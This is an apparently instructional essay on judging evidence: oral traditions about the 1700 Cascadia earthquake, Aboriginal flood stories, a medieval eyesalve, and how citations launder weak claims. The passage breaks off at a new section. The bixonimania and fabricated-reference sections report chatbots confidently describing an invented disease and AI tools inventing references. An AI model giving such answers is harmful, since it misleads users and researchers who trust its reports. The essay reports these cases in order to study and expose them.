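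Around midnight on 27 January 1700, the sea flooded houses at Miyako and rice paddies at Otsuchi, on Japan's Pacific coast. By the next morning it had reached a government storehouse at Tanabe, about 1,000 kilometres to the south-west. According to a merchant's notebook, partly reproduced in *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700* (Atwater, Musumi-Rokkaku and colleagues, 2015), no earthquake occurred. USGS's *The 1700 Cascadia Earthquake* reports that the headman of Miho warned villagers to flee and was puzzled that there had been no earthquake.

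*Time and size of a giant earthquake in Cascadia* (Satake and Shimazaki, 1996) found the source by elimination. Typhoons, which cause most storm surges in Japan, come between August and October, and the weather in central Japan that day was sunny or cloudy. South American writers of the period recorded great earthquakes, but none for that date. An Alaskan earthquake would have had to be larger than the magnitude 9.2 one of 1964, and no trace of one had been found. The case against Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, relied more on a lack of records, because the oldest earthquake record there dates from 1737. However, waves from Kamchatka should have shrunk along the Japanese coast, and these did not. That left Cascadia, where geologists had already found evidence of a great earthquake at about the right time.

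The tsunami reached Japan around midnight, which was about 15:00 Greenwich time on 27 January. A tsunami takes about 10 hours to cross from Cascadia, so the earthquake struck at about 05:00 Greenwich time, or 9 p.m. on 26 January in Cascadia. A magnitude 8 earthquake there would have raised a wave of only 0.3 metres in Japan, whereas a magnitude 9 earthquake would have raised one of about 2 metres, close to the height described in the documents.

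In *Japanese Tsunami Records from the January 1700 Earthquake in the Cascadia Subduction Zone*, Tsuji, Ueda and Satake (1998) checked the reliability of each original document. They count six independent ones, mostly local government records. These may not be fully independent, because Atwater and colleagues take the accounts of two of the places from the same official diary of the Morioka domain. But a clerk who copied reports from two harbours had no reason to invent matching waves in both, and the other records come from elsewhere.

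The Japanese proposal could be tested against tree rings. If the Cascadia earthquake happened in January 1700, the drowned cedars should have finished their growth ring for 1699 and never begun the next. Weather had worn the outer rings off the dead trunks, so the American researchers dug up roots that still had their bark. Yamaguchi, Atwater and colleagues (1997), in *Tree-ring dating the 1700 Cascadia earthquake*, matched the pattern of wide and narrow rings in the trunks to the pattern in old living cedars nearby, whose rings covered 994 years. They then matched the roots to the trunks. As a check, they radiocarbon-dated rings that the matching had placed at 1645–1655, and got 1648–1671.

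Their table lists seven cedar roots whose last ring grew in 1699, and one that lived until 1708. The seven date the earthquake to between August 1699 and May 1700, after one growing season ended and before the next began. *Tree ring evidence for an AD 1700 Cascadia earthquake in Washington* (Jacoby, Bunker and Benson, 1997) reports damage from the same winter in trees that survived into the 1990s. If the cedars had died in 1697 or 1703, the Japanese tsunami would have had to come from another source.

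### Nine stories and a date

Ludwin and colleagues already knew the date and hour of the earthquake when they tried to date it from stories. Nine of the stories they collected had enough information to estimate a range of years for it.

| Teller and date of telling | What the date rests on | Range |
|---|---|---|
| La'bid, 1930 | The tale is "seven generations old" | 1650–1825 |
| Unnamed, 1936 | A masked dance began about 12 generations ago | 1456–1756 |
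| Mrs Robert Joe, 1950 | Somebody obtained the mask five generations before hers | 1670–1795 |
| Unnamed, 1860 | A man in the story was a living chief's great-grandfather | 1655–1814 |
| Louis Nookmis, 1964 | Four generations before his grandfather's father | 1640–1740 |
| Unnamed, about 1875 | An old man's grandfather saw a survivor | 1600–1775 |
| Frank Allen, 1940 | Eight or nine generations from his grandfather | 1400–1715 |
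| Annie Miner Petersen, 1913 | Her grandfather saw an old woman who had survived | 1690–1805 |
| Susan Ned, about 1930, retold by Beverly Ward | "Shortly before the white man's time" | 1657–1777 |

Ludwin and colleagues assumed that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years. For a story told in year *Y* about an event *n* generations earlier, the simplest calculation is:

earliest date = *Y* − 40*n*; latest date = *Y* − 15*n*

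At 15 to 40 years per generation, La'bid's seven generations before 1930 give a date between 1650 and 1825. Each generation widens the range by 25 years, so the 12 generations of the masked dance give a range of 300 years. Where a story mentions a survivor, the dates also depend on three assumptions: nobody remembers events from before the age of five, nobody lives past 100, and an "old" person is at least 40.

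They then averaged the midpoints of the nine ranges, which gave 1690. Leaving out the earliest and latest midpoints gave 1701, which they call "remarkably consistent" with the true date. The match is less remarkable than that suggests, because the midpoints run from 1557 to 1747, with a median of 1717. With so few numbers scattered so widely, the average could easily have missed by 20 years or more.

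A better argument is that all nine ranges include the years 1690 to 1715. But each limit depends on a single story. Without Petersen's story the shared period would begin in 1670, and without Allen's it would end in 1740. Most of the ranges are also wide enough to fit other dates, and seven of the nine would fit a flood in 1750.

The stories may not all describe the same event, either. Four mention flooding but no shaking, and could refer to a tsunami from a distant earthquake. Tsunamis from South America reached Japan in 1730, 1751 and 1780. Two other stories date the origin of a ceremonial mask. Dancers on northern Vancouver Island associated the mask with earthquakes, but the link is faint in the mainland stories that supply the dates. These two stories add little support, though leaving them out changes the average only from 1690 to 1696. Three years earlier, McMillan and Hutchinson had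 considered some of the same stories and written that assigning them any specific date would be speculative.

Knowing the answer could have affected Ludwin and colleagues' choice of stories more than their arithmetic. They mapped 40 stories, fewer than a third of those they knew that mention shaking or flooding from the sea. They chose stories partly for clarity and partly for descriptions of things that happen in very large earthquakes. This is a sensible way to find earthquake stories, but it makes the collection look more uniform than the tradition was. They acknowledge that as much as 95% of the region's oral traditions may have disappeared before anyone recorded them, and that the rest may not be representative.

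Other researchers who knew about the earthquake read it into stories where it didn't belong. Two earlier studies had used a flood story from the Tillamook people of Oregon as evidence of an earthquake. McMillan and Hutchinson point out that Beaver causes the flood in that story and that nothing in it suggests a tsunami. In other flood stories from the region, the cause is continuous rain. Symbolic stories leave even more room for interpretation. A University of Washington release about the research describes a tale in which Thunderbird drives its talons into Whale, and Whale drags it to the bottom of the sea. Ludwin and colleagues infer shaking and surging water from this struggle. They may be right, since one version mentions both outright, but a reader who interprets stories this loosely could find evidence of an earthquake in most tales of monsters fighting.

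The people who wrote the stories down are less suspect on this point. They worked between the 1860s and 1964, before anyone had proposed a great Cascadia earthquake, so they couldn't have added one to the stories. But they could have added a flood. The story from about 1875 comes from an article on traditions of the "Deluge" by Myron Eells, a clergyman, who would have been listening for parallels to Noah's flood.

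### What each kind of evidence added

| Evidence | What it established | How far it was independent |
|---|---|---|
| Drowned marshes and forests | A great earthquake struck about 300 years ago | Fully |
| Japanese documents | The day, the hour and the approximate size | The documents fully; the choice of Cascadia as the source relied partly on the geology |
| Cedar roots | The winter of 1699–1700 | New physical evidence, which researchers sought in order to test the Japanese date |
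| Stories | What happened to people; a date within a century or so | The recordings fully; the selection and dating came after the answer |

The date would be just as secure without the stories, but they describe what the earthquake did to the people who lived there, which the other records don't. In Nookmis's account, the villagers on low ground had no time to get to their canoes, while those at House-Up-Against-Hill survived because the wave didn't reach them.

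The stories also contain one detail that later evidence could have contradicted. Nookmis thought the land shook at night, and an account from the Cowichan people of Vancouver Island, published in 1907, describes an earthquake that threw down houses in the middle of the night and a landslide that buried a village. Only in 1996 did researchers use Japanese documents to establish that the earthquake happened at night. Night is a fairly easy guess, so each story has a likelihood ratio of about 2 at most on this detail. The two together might reach 4, if neither community got its story from the other and storytellers don't generally prefer to set disasters in the dark. This support is modest and rests on a single word in each story, but both stories were recorded before anyone could have known that the word mattered.

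### Australian stories of drowned land

The Cascadia stories lasted between 160 and 264 years before someone recorded them. A few researchers believe traditions can last far longer. The Gitksan people of British Columbia tell of a giant grizzly bear that roared down a valley, tore up the trees and vanished into Seeley Lake. They argued in court that the story describes a landslide, and geologists found that a massive one had occurred there about 3,500 years ago.

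*Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast* (Nunn and Reid, 2016) presents Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast about the sea covering what had been dry land. Melting ice raised the sea around Australia until about 7,000 years ago, when it reached roughly its present level, so Nunn and Reid reason that most of the stories must be older than that.

For each place, they worked out how far the sea would have to drop for the details of the story to be true. To take an invented example, if people in a story walk to what is now an island, and the easiest route across the channel is now up to 20 metres deep, the sea must have been at least 20 metres lower. Geologists have upper and lower estimates of the sea level around Australia at each date in the past. The dates when these two estimates reach 20 metres below today's level are the earliest and latest dates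 at which anybody could last have made the walk. The results for the 21 places range from 7,250 to 13,070 years ago.

Matching a story to the sea-level curve dates the story only if it is a memory. The method would give an equally precise age to a story that somebody invented in 1850 about walking to the same island. In Cascadia, the trees and the Japanese documents gave a date independently of the stories. In Australia, the date comes from the curve itself, so the agreement between story and curve is no evidence that the date is right. For the same reason, the stories give the curve little support, although Nunn and Reid suggest that they corroborate it.

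Henige attacked claims of this kind in 2009, seven years before Nunn and Reid's article, in an essay titled *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe*. One problem is that no one wrote down an Aboriginal story before Europeans arrived, and by then missionaries and settlers were often there to tell people about Noah. Nunn and Reid's Australian sources vary in age. They include evidence given to a committee of the Victorian parliament in 1859 and a story about Botany Bay that Frances Bodkin, a Dharawal woman, heard from her mother. Nunn and Reid acknowledge that the identities of the stories' original owners are "largely lost", so nobody can ask most of the tellers where they got them. A defender can reply that Genesis says nothing about particular Australian bays and islands, and that the earliest recorders knew little or nothing about ice-age sea levels.

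Chance matches are harder to rule out. The rising sea covered about 2.5 million square kilometres of the landmass that once joined Australia to New Guinea, and nearly every stretch of the Australian coast lost land. A story about drowned land would therefore fit the geology almost anywhere on that coast. People may also have inferred the flooding from the landscape. An island close to shore, with the same trees as the mainland, looks as if it was once joined to it. In the Pacific Northwest, people pointed to beach sand and seashells far inland as proof of ancient floods. A story inferred this way would be correct even if nobody remembered the flooding. Inference explains stories about nearby islands better than stories about lost land far out of sight, so the stories with the widest drowned plains deserve the most attention.

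Henige's title names the deepest objection, which is that such claims can't be disproved. If a story matches the geology, its supporters call it a memory, and if it doesn't, they can call it a myth or say that it changed over time. Nunn and Reid respond partly by describing features of Aboriginal culture that would keep stories accurate. Reid has explained elsewhere that in some communities particular relatives have a duty to check that a child has learned a story properly. This makes it more believable that a story could survive for a few centuries. But at 25 years to a generation, 7,250 years is about 290 generations, and nobody has been able to observe this system for more than a few of them.

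*The archaeology of orality* (2023), by Hamacher, Nunn and colleagues, examines Tasmanian traditions that George Augustus Robinson, a colonial official, wrote down in the 1830s. One describes the sea flooding a land bridge to the mainland, which happened about 12,000 years ago. Another places a bright star near the southern pole of the sky. The researchers identify it as Canopus, which was closest to the pole about 14,000 years ago and is nowhere near it today. A star's position is a better test than a coastline because nobody could infer the old position from the present sky. The identification is the weak point, since the researchers chose Canopus partly because it fits.

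A fairer test would include coasts where the sea has retreated. Around Hudson Bay and the northern Baltic, the land has been rising since the ice melted, so people there had no drowned plains to remember. If they tell of drowned land as often as Aboriginal Australians do, the matches between Australian stories and past sea-level rise are weak evidence of memory. Whoever scores the stories shouldn't know which coast each one came from. Until such a test is done, a report can state that Aboriginal people in many places tell of land lost to the sea, and that Nunn and Reid regard these stories as memories more than 7,000 years old, but it shouldn't state that age as a fact.

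### A medieval eyesalve

Folk remedies are easier to test than stories of ancient floods, because a laboratory can make and try them. One of the best-known tests concerns a recipe in *Bald's Leechbook*, an English medical manuscript of the tenth century. The recipe is for treating a lump on the eyelid, probably a stye. It involves pounding garlic with another plant of the onion family, mixing them with wine and ox gall, leaving the mixture in a brass vessel for nine nights, straining it and applying it with a feather.

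Harrison, Roberts and colleagues made several batches of the remedy for *A 1,000-Year-Old Antimicrobial Remedy with Antistaphylococcal Activity* (2015). The Old English name of the second plant could mean onion or leek, so they tried both. The mixture killed *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of styes, even when the bacteria had formed a biofilm, a slimy layer that protects them from many antibiotics. It also killed about 90% of a drug-resistant strain in wound tissue from infected mice. No single ingredient did as well as the full recipe.

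Furner-Pardoe and colleagues (2020) found that the mixture also worked against several other species of bacteria. Allicin, a compound from garlic, explained much of the mixture's effect on free-floating bacteria, but the effect on biofilms required the other ingredients too. This makes the recipe less likely to be a random list that happened to include garlic.

Neither study tested the mixture on a person's eye. An assistant can report that it kills certain bacteria in the laboratory, but not that it cures styes, and a reader should not put home-made garlic and gall in an eye. The recipe's long survival adds little evidence that it works, because most styes clear up by themselves within a couple of weeks, and a healer would have seen nearly as many recoveries with a useless salve. The result is also weak evidence about the hundreds of other recipes in the manuscript, because Harrison and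 colleagues picked one whose ingredients already looked promising.

The manuscript was a good lead because it gave ingredients, a vessel and a waiting time, so a laboratory could follow the recipe. A website's statement that "our ancestors used garlic for infections" gives a researcher much less to test. In either case, an assistant should search for trials of the remedy and report what they measured. If it finds none, the tradition is evidence that people used the remedy and perhaps that they trusted it.

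### When a tradition supports a claim

A tradition supports a claim about a past event if the person who recorded it could not yet have known whether the claim was true, the tradition includes a detail that could have turned out wrong, and an outside record agrees with that detail. Otherwise, the assistant should treat the tradition only as a lead. This rule follows from the cases above, but nobody has tested it on AI research assistants.

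The Cowichan earthquake story meets the conditions. The text dates from 1907, before documents from Japan put the great earthquake at about 9 p.m., and it also places the shaking at night. The story is therefore some evidence that people on Vancouver Island felt that earthquake. This support covers only the parts of the story that the outside record addresses. La'bid's tale of the seven generations also describes a realistic event, an earthquake that brings down houses, but in the tale the village dogs cause it in revenge for bad treatment.

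Some of the Australian stories meet the first condition, but the sea-level curve fits too many possible stories for them to meet the others. The Thunderbird stories mostly fail because a reader has to interpret them before checking them. Such stories can still be useful leads. Researchers followed a story about a spirit boulder in West Seattle to the boulder itself, then found a huge prehistoric landslide leading to it on laser maps of the ground.

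The standard for oral tradition is no stricter than the one for written records. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada required judges to consider oral histories on an equal footing with more traditional kinds of evidence. An assistant can do the same by testing a story as it would test an insurer's ledger, and by not assuming the ledger is true because it is written down. It also shouldn't assume that a community had no story about an event, such as an earthquake, because none was recorded. McMillan and Hutchinson warn that ethnographers worked much more intensively with some peoples than with others.

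A report that uses a tradition should name the teller, the community, the person who recorded it and the date, as it would name an author and an edition. Readers cannot check a source identified only as "Native legend." The community's own name, such as Nuu-chah-nulth, is better than a label used by early writers, such as Nootka. Tellers' names also need checking against later work. McMillan and Hutchinson, following the 1991 book, attribute the Pachena Bay story to Louie Clamhouse, but Ludwin and colleagues corrected this to Louis Nookmis on the word of Nookmis's descendant.

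The community may also have a better text. The published translation of Nookmis's story was too unclear to be dated, and Dennis found the count of four generations only when working from the new translation. An assistant should look for a nation's own website, museum or publications before it relies on an outsider's summary. Some stories also have owners. On Vancouver Island, particular families own certain dances and their origin stories by inheritance, and can pass them on by marriage. A report can cite what a family has allowed into print, but a user who wants to retell or perform the story should ask the family first.

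## Tracing a repeated claim back to its origin

A flood story changes as people retell it, and nobody can go back to hear the first telling. A claim in books and scientific papers can change just as much from one citation to the next, because many readers don't open the cited sources even though they could. By the time an AI research assistant searches for the claim, dozens of respectable pages may repeat it, all relying on a single guess.

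### How a weak claim gains authority

In *citation laundering*, a weak or false claim gains authority through repeated citation. An author who trusts a colleague's footnote can launder a claim by accident.

Sometimes each author stretches the claim a little, until a finding about hospital patients becomes one about everybody. In other cases, an author offers a guess and the next author cites it without the word "may". A reader who opened the source would see either change. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes these as quotation errors, which are harder to detect than errors in a reference's details, such as a wrong date.

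An encyclopaedia and the press can also cite each other in a circle. In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, which gave Wikipedia's editors something to cite, as Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014. An assistant that finds both the article and the newspapers will count them as confirming each other unless it checks which came first.

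A *ghost reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist. It may start with a chatbot, a fraud or a muddled note, and it spreads when authors copy it from one another's reference lists. *Are 72 % of all Norwegian doctors depressed?* (2013), an editorial in a medical journal, suggests that copying from these lists without looking at the sources is perhaps the most widespread problem with references.

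### When a guess becomes a finding

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind one medical claim. Many researchers believed that β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and recorded the 675 citations they gave for their statements about it.

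He compared ten papers that contained experimental data on the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so favouritism towards a well-known group doesn't fully explain why they were ignored.

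Review articles then made the evidence look much larger than it was. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Suppose ten new papers each cite four reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments. That makes 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 paths to only four experiments. In the real network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. One review article with no new data on the question lay on 63% of all the paths.

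Search engines make this a problem for AI research assistants. Greenberg identified the most authoritative papers by the pattern of links between them, and many search engines identify authoritative web pages the same way. The ten most authoritative papers all endorsed the claim, so a search tool that ranks results this way could fill an assistant's first page with them.

Some claims in the network began as guesses. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this *citation transmutation*. He found this claim in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Three other papers cited a study as confirming that the protein accumulates, although the study had found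 no accumulation in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained contained similar distortions, and some used them to justify the research.

Greenberg did not test whether amyloid injures muscle, so the claim could still be true. He recalculated the network as though every author who supported the claim had also acknowledged the critical results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too, which would have left readers with an open question. He suspects that many authors never knew about those papers because no review article mentioned them. One disease can't show how common such distortions are, and another reader might classify some of the sentences differently. (A colleague checked his reading of 17% of the papers.)

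### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 who received the drugs. Jick later said the study had not followed patients after they left hospital.

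Other authors later cited the letter in a debate about a different question, whether people with chronic pain could safely take opioids for months or years. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of it, while eleven other letters the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11. Of the 608 articles citing the letter, 439 (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The second figure is more damaging, because an author could accurately cite the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among hospital patients. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", encouraged the mistake by leaving out the hospital. In 2001 *Time* magazine called the letter a "landmark study".

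David Juurlink, one of Leung's co-authors, told The Daily Beast that many of the authors had clearly not read the letter. In several cases they had cited a recent article that cited it.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. Citations rose after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, but a count of citations can't show what doctors read or why they prescribed a drug. It does show that most of these authors left out the condition that limited the finding.

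Readers once had to visit a library to see the letter. According to BBC's *Opioid crisis*, Juurlink believes the same misinformation would not spread today because anyone can read the original online. An AI research assistant can open it in seconds, but that only helps if the assistant reads it. Researchers have since cited papers that were free to read online and labelled as invented in their own text.

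### A correction that nobody had checked

A correction can spread without evidence too. Many people believe that spinach is unusually rich in iron, and scientists have a popular explanation for the error. According to this story, German chemists in the nineteenth century misplaced a decimal point and overstated the iron content tenfold, and nobody noticed until the 1930s. Authors often tell it to warn others to check their sources.

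In *Academic Urban Legends* (2014), the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal showed that the story itself had no source. According to a summary of his argument in The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, the citations lead back through the 1930s to the 1890s without reaching either the mistake or the study that corrected it. Versions of the story also disagree on the dates. The criminologist Mike Sutton had done much of the investigation in 2010.

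| Version of the story | Date of the mistake | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Bender, in the 1970s | 1870, in figures published by E. von Wolff | Professor Schupan, in 1937 |
| Usual version, according to The Scholarly Kitchen | 1890s | German scientists in the 1930s, whose names vary |
| Summary in the Norwegian editorial | 1930s | Not stated |

Sutton's blog The Dysology Hypothesis (2010) quotes Bender's cautious version, that spinach's fame "appears to have been based on a misplaced decimal point". Terry Hamblin, another professor, presented the story as true in a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article about fake research. Hamblin later agreed that the story had probably come from *Reader's Digest*, but that magazine printed it eight years after his article. A person's memory of where a fact came from needs checking, just as a language model's does.

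The decimal-point story may have started with a real error. *The wrong old narrative* reports finding a decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article, but that article was about the iron in dried peas and beans. Bender may have remembered the error and attached it to spinach, which is plausible but still a guess about his memory.

None of this shows that spinach is a good source of iron. The Scholarly Kitchen describes it as nothing special, and Mielewczik and Moll's *Spinach in Blunderland* calls the belief that it contains a lot of iron one of the longest-standing myths in science. The belief about spinach and the story of the decimal point are separate claims, and an assistant has to check each of them. Readers of a good debunking can easily forget this, because they feel that somebody has already done the checking.

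### A disease with a disclaimer

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out misinformation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began spreading it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The disease supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, and came from using a computer screen.

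The preprints about bixonimania were full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Yet in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids.

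Osmanovic Thunström presents the case as one about training data, but at least some of the chatbots may have found the documents by searching. Copilot uses web search, and a few months is a short time to train and release a new model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she put the word in several kinds of source to make it seem credible to an AI system, so four documents from one team could pass for a small medical literature.

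A peer-reviewed paper in the medical journal *Cureus* soon cited the fake preprints, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. The newsletter AI Central reports that an inquiry from *Nature* prompted the retraction, and that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who let AI tools compile their references without checking them. Until then, someone who looked up the disease could have found the preprints, confident chatbot answers and the *Cureus* paper, all of which relied on the same fabrication.

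People also exaggerated the story of the hoax. A viral thread in May claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central explains that the number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day. But AI Central itself says that the journal's peer reviewers cited the preprints, although a paper's authors write its reference list.

Smithsonian magazine indicates that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania to a user in 2025. The disease now has its own Wikipedia page, and a chatbot that searches for the name will find articles about the hoax, so current chatbots should describe it as invented. A correct answer would no longer show that they can recognise a fake disease, because journalists have already exposed this one. The preprint server has also removed the papers, so an assistant that traces the claim today has to rely on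 accounts from people who read them.

### References to works that do not exist

Unlike the bixonimania preprints, which readers could open while they were online, a ghost reference cites a work that never existed. Chatbots invent references to archives, where it is hard to prove that a document doesn't exist, but they also invent journal articles, which researchers can look for in large databases.

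In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million medical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 for references to works that don't exist. Their system looked up each reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and used AI to distinguish missing works from real ones with abbreviated titles. It checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated, or about one in 24,000.

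The table combines yearly figures from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) with rates from HealthDay.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

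HealthDay calls the figures in the last column a "fabrication rate" without saying what they count. They must count references, because 1 in 277 papers is only 36 papers in 10,000. The twelvefold rise cited in news reports is also a rise in references, while the proportion of papers affected rose about tenfold.

The true rate could be higher. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the papers contained 126 million references in a suitable format, so the check left out about 29 million. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no existing publication, so a real title with invented authors would have passed. Google Scholar also lists some works found only in other papers' references. A ghost reference may therefore get its own entry and look real if enough authors copy it.

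The audit could also have counted real works as fabricated if they were so obscure that none of the four databases listed them. It doesn't show who or what produced each reference. Topaz and colleagues mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. The sharp rise gives reason to suspect AI, but it doesn't establish the cause in any one paper.

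Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fake, and that other authors have already cited some of the fabricated works. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team had flagged remained uncorrected.

Computer scientists have the same problem. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked the final versions of papers accepted by four leading conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which cover machine learning, and USENIX Security. They counted works that did not exist and references with substantially wrong authors, but not small errors such as a wrong year. Usually less than 1% of references failed. But a conference paper may cite 50 works, so even a 0.5% failure rate would mean one bad reference for every four papers. In 2025, roughly one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references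 that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers also had invented references.

This rate can't be compared directly with the medical one, because the conference study also counted wrong authors. In both studies, ghost references got through peer review. Checking for them is cheap, at about four cents a paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, but it only confirms that the cited work exists, so it would have passed every citation of Porter and Jick's letter.

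### What copied misprints reveal

Misprints can help estimate how often authors copy references from one another. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper. A misprint, such as a wrong page number, appeared in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times, and that many authors are very unlikely to have made the same typing error independently.

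Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that an author who works from the original paper will occasionally make a new mistake, while an author who copies the reference from somebody else's list will repeat an old one. Each different misprint had one originator, so 45 of the 196 authors may have worked from the original and the other 151 copied:

share of authors who read the original ≈ different misprints ÷ all misprints = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

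Copying a correct reference leaves no sign, so the estimate assumes that authors with correct references had read the paper about as often as authors with misprinted ones. A fuller mathematical model gave a figure of about 20%.

The calculation measures copying more directly than reading. A careful scholar may read a paper and then paste its reference from a list, so the proportion who read what they cite could be well above 20%. It could also be lower, since someone who copies a reference can introduce a new misprint. Reference software has made pasting normal, which weakens the method for recent papers.

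A shared error can help an assistant tell whether two pages have the same origin. In 2005 the botanist David Bellamy wrote in a letter to *New Scientist* that 555 of 625 monitored glaciers were growing. Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals* reports that he had relied on a website that gave the share as 55% and cited a nonexistent article in *Science*. He apparently tried to type "55%" and missed the shift key, which produced 555. A page that repeats the figure of 555 glaciers almost certainly got it from Bellamy, directly or through someone else, even if it cites another source.

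An invented word also makes a claim traceable. Osmanovic Thunström said she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs" through the whole system. Since her team had coined "bixonimania", anyone who described it as a disease must have got the idea from them, directly or through other sources.

Copying is harder to detect when the copied material is correct, because two careful authors would agree on a plain fact without copying. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with authors who learn about a work from a later paper but cite only the original. It looks for papers with similar text and overlapping reference lists. An assistant can make a rougher comparison by searching for a distinctive phrase.

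### How to trace a claim

An assistant doesn't have time to trace every claim it reads, so it should start with the ones its conclusion depends on and with suspiciously precise numbers. The steps below follow from these cases, but no study has measured how often they would lead an assistant to the true origin.

1. **Follow each citation back.** Copy the claim exactly as it appears, open the source cited for it, and repeat. At each source, ask whether its authors observed the thing themselves or cited someone else. Reviews and news articles are useful mainly for their references. If a source cites nothing, search for earlier uses of the claim's most distinctive words.
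2. **Open the earliest source.** Read the relevant passage, since an abstract or snippet may leave out the important condition. Check that it is the right document, too. When a user called kristopher reposted Leung and colleagues' analysis on a discussion forum, one reader mistook it for the 1980 letter because of its title, and asked how it could contain figures from 2015.
3. **Compare the wording at each link.** Put the versions in order of date and look for lost conditions ("hospitalized"), lost doubt ("may") and changed numbers. The link where the wording changes is often where the error began.
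4. **Look for shared errors.** A common misprint, odd figure or invented term suggests that several pages have one origin.
5. **Search for what the chain left out.** Someone who only follows citations backwards will find the sources that earlier authors chose to cite. In the muscle disease literature, that would usually have meant missing the six critical papers. The assistant should search for the subject itself, for example "β-amyloid in muscle biopsies", and for retractions and corrections. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has added a note to the 1980 letter warning that authors cited it "heavily and uncritically".
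6. **Stop at an observation or a dead end.** An observation is a measurement, a record or an account by someone who was there. A dead end is a source that doesn't exist, can't be opened or doesn't contain the claim. The assistant should note where it stopped.

The last step can lead to quite different results, and the assistant should treat the claim accordingly.

| Where the trace ends | Example | What to do with the claim |
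|---|---|---|
| An observation of the thing claimed | Cedar roots whose last ring grew in 1699 | Cite the observation and assess how good it is |
| An observation of something narrower | The 1980 letter on hospital patients | Put back the missing conditions |
| A guess | Amyloid deposits as an early change | Present it as a guess and look for later tests |
| An invention | Bixonimania | Leave it out, or report it as an invention |
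| Nothing | The decimal point in the spinach figures | Drop the citation and look for other evidence |

If a citation can't be traced to an original source, it is unreliable, but the claim it supports may still be true. Writers have often quoted William Stewart, the US Surgeon General in the late 1960s, as saying it was time to close the book on infectious diseases. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traced the quotation to people who recalled his remarks more than two decades later. Nobody had found a transcript of the speech, and the quotation later appeared in print with an incorrect citation. But many sources from 1948 to the mid-1980s show that doctors, among them a Nobel laureate, believed medicine had conquered infection. An assistant writing about that belief should cite those sources instead of the Stewart quotation.

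## Combining sources that may have copied one another

After tracing a claim, an assistant often has several sources that agree but no proof of how they are related. Two newspapers may each have sent a reporter, or one may have rewritten the other's story. A simple model, illustrated with invented figures, shows how much this matters.

### What one report is worth

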